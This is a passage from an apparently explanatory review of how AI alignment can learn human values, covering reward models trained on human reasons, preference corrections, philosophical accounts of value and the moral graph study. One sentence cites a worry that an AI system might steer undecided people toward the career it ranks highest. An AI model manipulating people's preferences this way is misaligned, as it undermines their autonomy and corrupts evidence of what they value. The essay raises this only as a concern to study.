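If a critique gets three points right, misses one and gets one wrong, it scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67, so getting a point wrong lowers the score more than leaving it out. On all seven benchmarks, reward models trained with these scores outperformed models trained on labels alone and models trained with two earlier methods that use human critiques. But a much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, converted the human critiques into the first checklists and may have added information that wasn't in them.

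### Letting people correct the inference

A developer can show people an inferred reason for their choice and let them correct it, instead of asking them to explain the choice from scratch. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this in *From Weights to Words* with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. A language model first suggested reasons for choosing either option in many pairs. It then condensed them into ten dimensions for each topic, such as privacy and tradition for dilemmas, or humour and emotional depth for films. A preference model used 20 choices from each person to estimate how much each dimension mattered to them.

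Even without corrections, these dimensions predicted people's other choices better than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. A standard statistical method for finding dimensions did about as well for films and slightly worse for dilemmas. Describing the dimensions in plain language therefore did not reduce accuracy.

In two other groups, participants saw three inferences after each choice. One group could accept or remove each inference, and the other could change its strength on a five-level scale. For example, someone who picked a sad historical film might see that they "love" emotional depth and change this to "indifferent" because they chose it for the history. These are the changes in accuracy compared with using the same ten dimensions without corrections:

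| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove | +4.5 points | –0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and their advantage shrank as it saw more. They also worked best when the model gave them a fairly small weight. This suggests that people's corrections contain information, but not enough to override their choices.

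Letting participants accept or remove inferences about their film preferences did not make predictions more accurate, yet participants clearly favoured the summaries that included their corrections. They may have recognised something about themselves that 20 choices couldn't reveal, or they may have liked summaries that repeated what they had just told the system. Nisbett and Wilson's findings make the second explanation plausible, since people can find a reason convincing even when it did not affect them.

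The accuracy gain has a similar weakness. All the choices came from one short session, and participants saw inferences throughout. Someone who had just accepted that they value privacy might choose the more private option next time to be consistent. Testing the corrected model on choices made several weeks later would show whether it had captured a lasting concern.

### Who wrote the reasons, and what improved?

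The main results depend on who supplied the reasons and what the researchers measured:

| Source of the reasons | Predicting people's choices | Quality of the trained model | Reflecting people's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who chose | Better on HelpSteer3 (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*); better on dilemmas, mixed on films (Wojtowicz and colleagues) | Better creative writing (*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*); no clear gain beyond regularisation for a robot (Nayak and colleagues) | People preferred corrected summaries, but nobody tested later choices (Wojtowicz and colleagues) |
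| People commenting on single responses | Slightly better at predicting human judgements of specific qualities (*RLBFF*) | Better, but with a different kind of reward model from the baseline (*RLBFF*) | Untested |
| A language model | Less data needed for images (*RationalRewards*) | Higher win rates (Just and colleagues); higher only with other changes (Kim and colleagues) | Untested |

Peng and colleagues' experiment does not fit the table because participants followed assigned rules. CoVal is closer to measuring values because its participants rated criteria for a good response. It used the criteria to score responses, but did not test whether training a model on the criteria made it reflect people's values better.

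The 2026 studies that train text models on human-written reasons all use HelpSteer3, whose instructions left annotators little room for personal views, so the dataset is a poor test of whether training can capture people's values. Meta's Community Alignment dataset would be a better test, because its annotators gave their own opinions and often judged many prompts. No published study seems to have trained a model on these annotators' explanations and tested whether the model predicts the same people's later choices on contested questions.

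It is also unclear whether the chooser's own reasons are more useful than reasons another person or a model gives for the same choices. No published study seems to have compared all three on the same set of comparisons. If all three improved predictions of the chooser's later choices equally, the benefit would come from general knowledge of what makes a response good. If the chooser's reasons improved predictions more, they would contain something about that person that an outsider could not guess.

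## When choices vary, what counts as a person's values?

Predicting someone's later choices is a good test of a model only if those choices show what the person values. Alignment researchers often assume that they do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers in the field, finds that most of them leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in.

The assumption is hardest to defend when choices vary. Suppose an annotator rates an answer about compulsory voting that sets out both sides without favouring either. The annotator gives it 84 out of 100 on Monday and 54 on Tuesday. (One PRISM participant's ratings of the neutral reply about Kanye West varied in much the same way.) Philosophers and economists offer at least four accounts of what a person values, which differ on what these two ratings measured.

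### What people choose

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to explain what consumers buy without referring to their minds. Economists had already given up on measuring pleasure, but they still assumed that consumers rank goods in their heads. Samuelson objected that nobody can observe those rankings either, and that economists believed in them mainly because they led to plausible predictions about demand.

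Later economists defined preferences in terms of choices, so that a person prefers X to Y if they choose X when they could have had Y. This works only if choices are consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, the usual condition is that someone who picks X over Y does not pick Y over X on another occasion, unless the two are tied.

Samuelson was writing about shopping, and the claim that choices reveal values goes further. It appeals to developers because they can record choices without guessing what people think or trusting what they say. But suppose the annotator also twice compares the neutral answer with one that argues for compulsory voting, picking the neutral one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The choices alone don't show whether the annotator is indifferent, has changed their mind or has no consistent preference.

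People can also break the consistency condition for good reasons. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a visitor stays for tea with a friend when the alternative is going home, but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the friend from the offer.

A more basic problem is that the same choices fit very different explanations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even observers who favour the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour can't rule out absurd ones, such as that the person always tries to get what they like least. Learning preferences from choices therefore requires assuming something about how people choose.

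Even a perfectly consistent annotator might give a high rating because they enjoyed a response, care about public debate, or think a company should stay neutral. The economist Amartya Sen raised this problem in *Rational Fools* (1977). He described a single ranking that must represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and behaviour, and asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?"

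### What people would want if they knew more

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, John Harsanyi distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones. Suppose Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. If he knew the facts, he would ask for medicine A. Harsanyi thinks Ron's true interests depend on this informed preference.

The philosopher Peter Railton gives a more detailed version, influenced by Richard Brandt's work on rational desire. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach, craves milk and doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so Railton concludes that clear fluids are good for him. Railton doesn't ask what the informed Lonnie would want for himself, because their situations differ. The actual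 Lonnie would benefit from more information, which a fully informed person doesn't need.

This account explains how people can be wrong about their own good without making anyone else the judge of it. Harsanyi mentions that Freud, dying in great pain, refused strong painkillers so that he could think clearly. Most people would choose differently, but if Freud had considered the facts, his preference counts as informed.

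On this view, one of the annotator's ratings may be better evidence than the other. If the annotator skimmed the answer on Monday and noticed on Tuesday that it left out an important argument, the 54 is probably closer to their informed preference. If they were just irritable on Tuesday, the 84 is closer. There may also be no single right rating, since Railton accepts that an informed person might find several sets of wants equally appealing.

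The main difficulty is that nobody can observe an informed preference. Railton also points out that giving people the necessary information may change the desires one is trying to measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions that people made after longer deliberation, but in the kidney experiments people spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice, so this approach would have favored the answers each person gave less often.

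Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that an idealised self can settle what a person values. People can consult many hypothetical versions of themselves, but they still have to decide how much authority to give each one. Carlsmith concludes that "you must actively create yourself".

### What people treat as reasons

A third approach is to identify people's values by what they count as reasons. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon points out that betraying a friend to gain several new ones would not show how much someone values friendship, because valuing friendship includes seeing a friend's trust as a reason for loyalty. Elizabeth Anderson adds that people value things in different ways, such as by loving, respecting or admiring them, and can't always compare them on one scale.

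Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this idea to AI. A preference records only that a person considers one option better than another, so it doesn't show how they would judge a new case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three steps. A person evaluates the options against each of their concerns, combines these evaluations into a ranking where possible, and then acts on the ranking.

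Suppose the annotator cares about fairness and directness. On both days they would give the neutral answer 90 for fairness and 30 for directness, and the answer that argues for compulsory voting 30 and 80. If w is the weight on fairness,

rating = w × fairness + (1 – w) × directness

| | Weight on fairness | Neutral answer | One-sided answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.9 | 84 | 35 |
| Tuesday | 0.4 | 54 | 60 |

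The annotator's favourite answer changes even though they have the same two concerns and evaluate each answer the same way. Unstable choices therefore don't prove that the concerns behind them are unstable. The annotator may have pictured a student writing an essay when rating on Monday and a friend asking for advice when rating on Tuesday, in which case both ratings make sense.

This explanation can be tested. If one answer is as fair as another and more direct, the annotator should rate it higher on both days, whatever weights they give to fairness and directness. If the annotator reverses that judgement too, changing weights can't be the reason.

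An annotator's stable concerns may still not be enough for a developer, because a chatbot has to give priority to either fairness or directness when they conflict. If the weight the annotator gives to each changes from day to day for no reason, the annotator has no stable view about this trade-off. The reasons account also depends on finding out people's reasons, and people often leave out or misidentify what influenced them.

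### What people settle by deciding

Perhaps the annotator had no fixed weights before rating the answer. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the encyclopedia, argued that reasons don't come with exact weights and that people assign the weights while deciding: "The process not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them." Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments fit this view, since people seemed to weigh the same facts differently when choosing between bets and when pricing them.

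The best argument for the constructive view is that some comparisons seem to have no pre-existing answer. The encyclopedia distinguishes three kinds of gaps in people's preferences: those that reflection could fill in only one way, those it could fill in several ways, and those it can't fill at all. For example, someone may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids of Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda, however long they think about it.

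On this account, the annotator had no rating already in mind and made a separate decision each time, giving 84 once and 54 the other time. Averaging the two to get 69 would therefore not recover an underlying rating.

One objection is that if deciding creates the value, people could never decide wrongly, yet an annotator who misreads an answer has clearly made a mistake. A defender can reply that people have their reasons before they decide, and that deciding only settles how much each reason counts. The annotator's mistake was then to give weight to something that wasn't in the answer.

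That reply leaves a practical problem, because whoever frames the question can influence the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that an AI system might steer people who have not yet formed a career preference towards the career it ranks highest. If someone later says they are happy with that career, that doesn't show they would have chosen it without the steering.

### Consistent choices can mislead too

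If the annotator had rated the neutral answer 84 every day for a month, that would rule out random clicking, but it wouldn't show that they valued neutrality. They might give a high rating to anything with tidy paragraphs, or always follow what they think is company policy.

Harsanyi gives the example of a person who compulsively washes their hands many times a day. The behaviour is very consistent, but Harsanyi thinks it goes against the person's true preferences. He also excludes from true preferences any tastes that people have talked themselves into because they are fashionable.

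People's circumstances can have a similar effect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argue that people adapt their preferences to what is available, sometimes under oppressive conditions. In a much milder case, someone who has only used chatbots that avoid taking sides may come to expect neutrality and rate it highly. Their ratings would be stable, but a week with a franker chatbot might change them. On the informed-preference account, the later ratings would be better evidence of the person's values if they had learned something relevant, but not if they had merely got used to the new chatbot.

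### Aligning AI with a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose assistants should stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. They propose aligning these systems with the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. Their paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't test the proposal on a model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works somewhat like this. Annotators usually judge how well a response follows instructions or avoids harm, rather than saying what they want for themselves. The paper calls these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. Such labels are useful evidence about a standard, but they provide little evidence about what would be good for the annotator overall, and a reward model trained on them may not work in other contexts.

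This suggests that the annotator may have judged the answer as an encyclopedia entry on Monday and as advice on Tuesday. It could be excellent as one and poor as the other, which would also explain the different ratings. Developers could remove this source of variation by specifying the role.

The proposal still relies partly on judgements that can be unstable, because people have to say what a good assistant would do. On compulsory voting, one person might want it to stay neutral, another might want it to say which arguments are stronger, and a third might change their mind between Monday and Tuesday. Agreeing on a standard would give the developer a legitimate answer to train on, even if no individual's ratings were stable. But the legitimacy would come from the agreement, and the labels would no longer be evidence of each person's values.

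### Asking people what matters

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect values directly. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and care about for their own sake. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, being able to talk intimately there counts as a value, while the restaurant being open is only a practical requirement.

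Five hundred Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, each picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. The second is about a boy who won't do his homework, and the third is about the weapons that rioters used on January 6th. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed each participant about what the answer should take into account. If the participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan protected, or asked about a time when they had acted on it. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card, including some who began with statements such as "Abortion is murder".

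The cards could reveal common ground that is hard to see in slogans. On the abortion question, one card was about helping the girl make her own choice without pushing an agenda, another was about helping her find people with more life experience, and a chatbot could do both.

To compare values, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Here "wiser" means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with other concerns. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" has 85 values and 100 arrows.

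The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method that Google developed for ranking web pages. A value gains more in this ranking from beating one that has itself beaten others. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women with experience of the abortion decision expressed most often, rose in the ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers see this as a sign that the method can bring out expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance, though it is only one example.

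About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position, even when others had judged another value wiser. But the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can also approve of a polished description that doesn't match what they would choose. Klingefjord and colleagues didn't report a second interview, so nobody knows whether the annotator with two ratings would produce the same card on both days. They also hadn't yet trained a model on the graph.

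Participants may have agreed about wisdom partly because the researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could influence the votes. Showing other participants equally persuasive stories favoring the opposite change would be a useful check.

The researchers also point out that the graph is coherent, with just one small cycle (a loop in which each value is judged wiser than the last). But 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, and the 100 arrows cover at most 3% of them, so there were few opportunities for a cycle. The researchers left out the conflicts they couldn't resolve, which arose about 4% of the time.

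Participants were about as likely to approve of cards written for a different question (38.3%) as of cards written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to mean that the values carry over to new situations. The cards might also have been so general that they suited almost any question, which would make them less useful for choosing between specific answers.

### Is talk too cheap?

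A standard reason economists trust choices over interviews is that people can easily say they value honesty, but acting on it may mean giving up money or comfort. According to the encyclopedia, people's answers may reflect other wishes, such as for privacy or status. Someone who wants to seem open-minded can tell a chatbot that they value balance, then read only one side. Stray and colleagues found a similar gap in their study of political answers, where agreement affected people's ratings more than their comments suggested.

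Klingefjord and colleagues believe their cards are harder to fake, because people know what to pay attention to only if they have lived by the value. That may be true when people describe a value unaided, but it is less convincing when GPT-4 asks the questions and writes the card, since GPT-4 could turn a few vague remarks into something detailed and plausible.

The economists' argument also supports preference labels less than it might seem, because choices are hard to fake only when people have to live with the results. An annotator who picks the wrong answer about voting loses nothing, because the advice goes to a stranger. In this respect, a preference label is more like a stated opinion than a purchase. An annotator's decision to keep using a frank assistant, or to pay for it, would be better evidence of their values, although people also pay for things they wish they could give up.

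### Do reasons come after the judgement?

Interviews and written reasons would be even less useful if reasoning had little influence on people's judgements. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people construct their reasoning afterwards. In an interview for Pacific Standard's *Big Ideas in Social Science*, he cites brain studies in which regions associated with emotion play a large part and reasoning areas sometimes become active much later.

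If this is right, the annotator disliked the neutral answer on Tuesday and then came up with the reason "it avoids the question". Nisbett and Wilson's experiments make this plausible. But reasoning that comes after the first reaction could still correct it.

In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Cordelia Fine replies that reasoning can sometimes interrupt an automatic judgement, and that some intuitions result from earlier reasoning. A doctor who instantly objects to treating a patient without consent may have worked out why years ago. Haidt's claim about the moment of judgement could then be true of this doctor even though reasons had shaped the judgement.

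Haidt's theory also allows for people changing each other's minds, because it emphasises social influence over private reasoning. Annotation studies show signs of this. OpenAI's researchers agreed more often after discussing their comparisons of summaries, and annotators in *VariErr NLI* rejected some of their own explanations after reading other people's. Neither result proves that better arguments caused these changes. In Klingefjord and colleagues' study, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, which is a weaker claim than saying they had changed their own.

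Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a different reply, that a reason may justify a judgement even if it didn't cause it. A developer may want an AI system to act on what people can justify. This makes sense if the aim is to agree on standards for an assistant, but it doesn't help a developer predict what an annotator will choose next.

For prediction, whether a reason guides later judgements matters more than whether it came before the first one. The annotator may have invented "it avoids the question" after giving the 54. If they then start marking down other evasive answers, including ones whose conclusions they like, they have come to care about evasiveness. The reason was probably an excuse if they praise the next evasive answer that favours their side.
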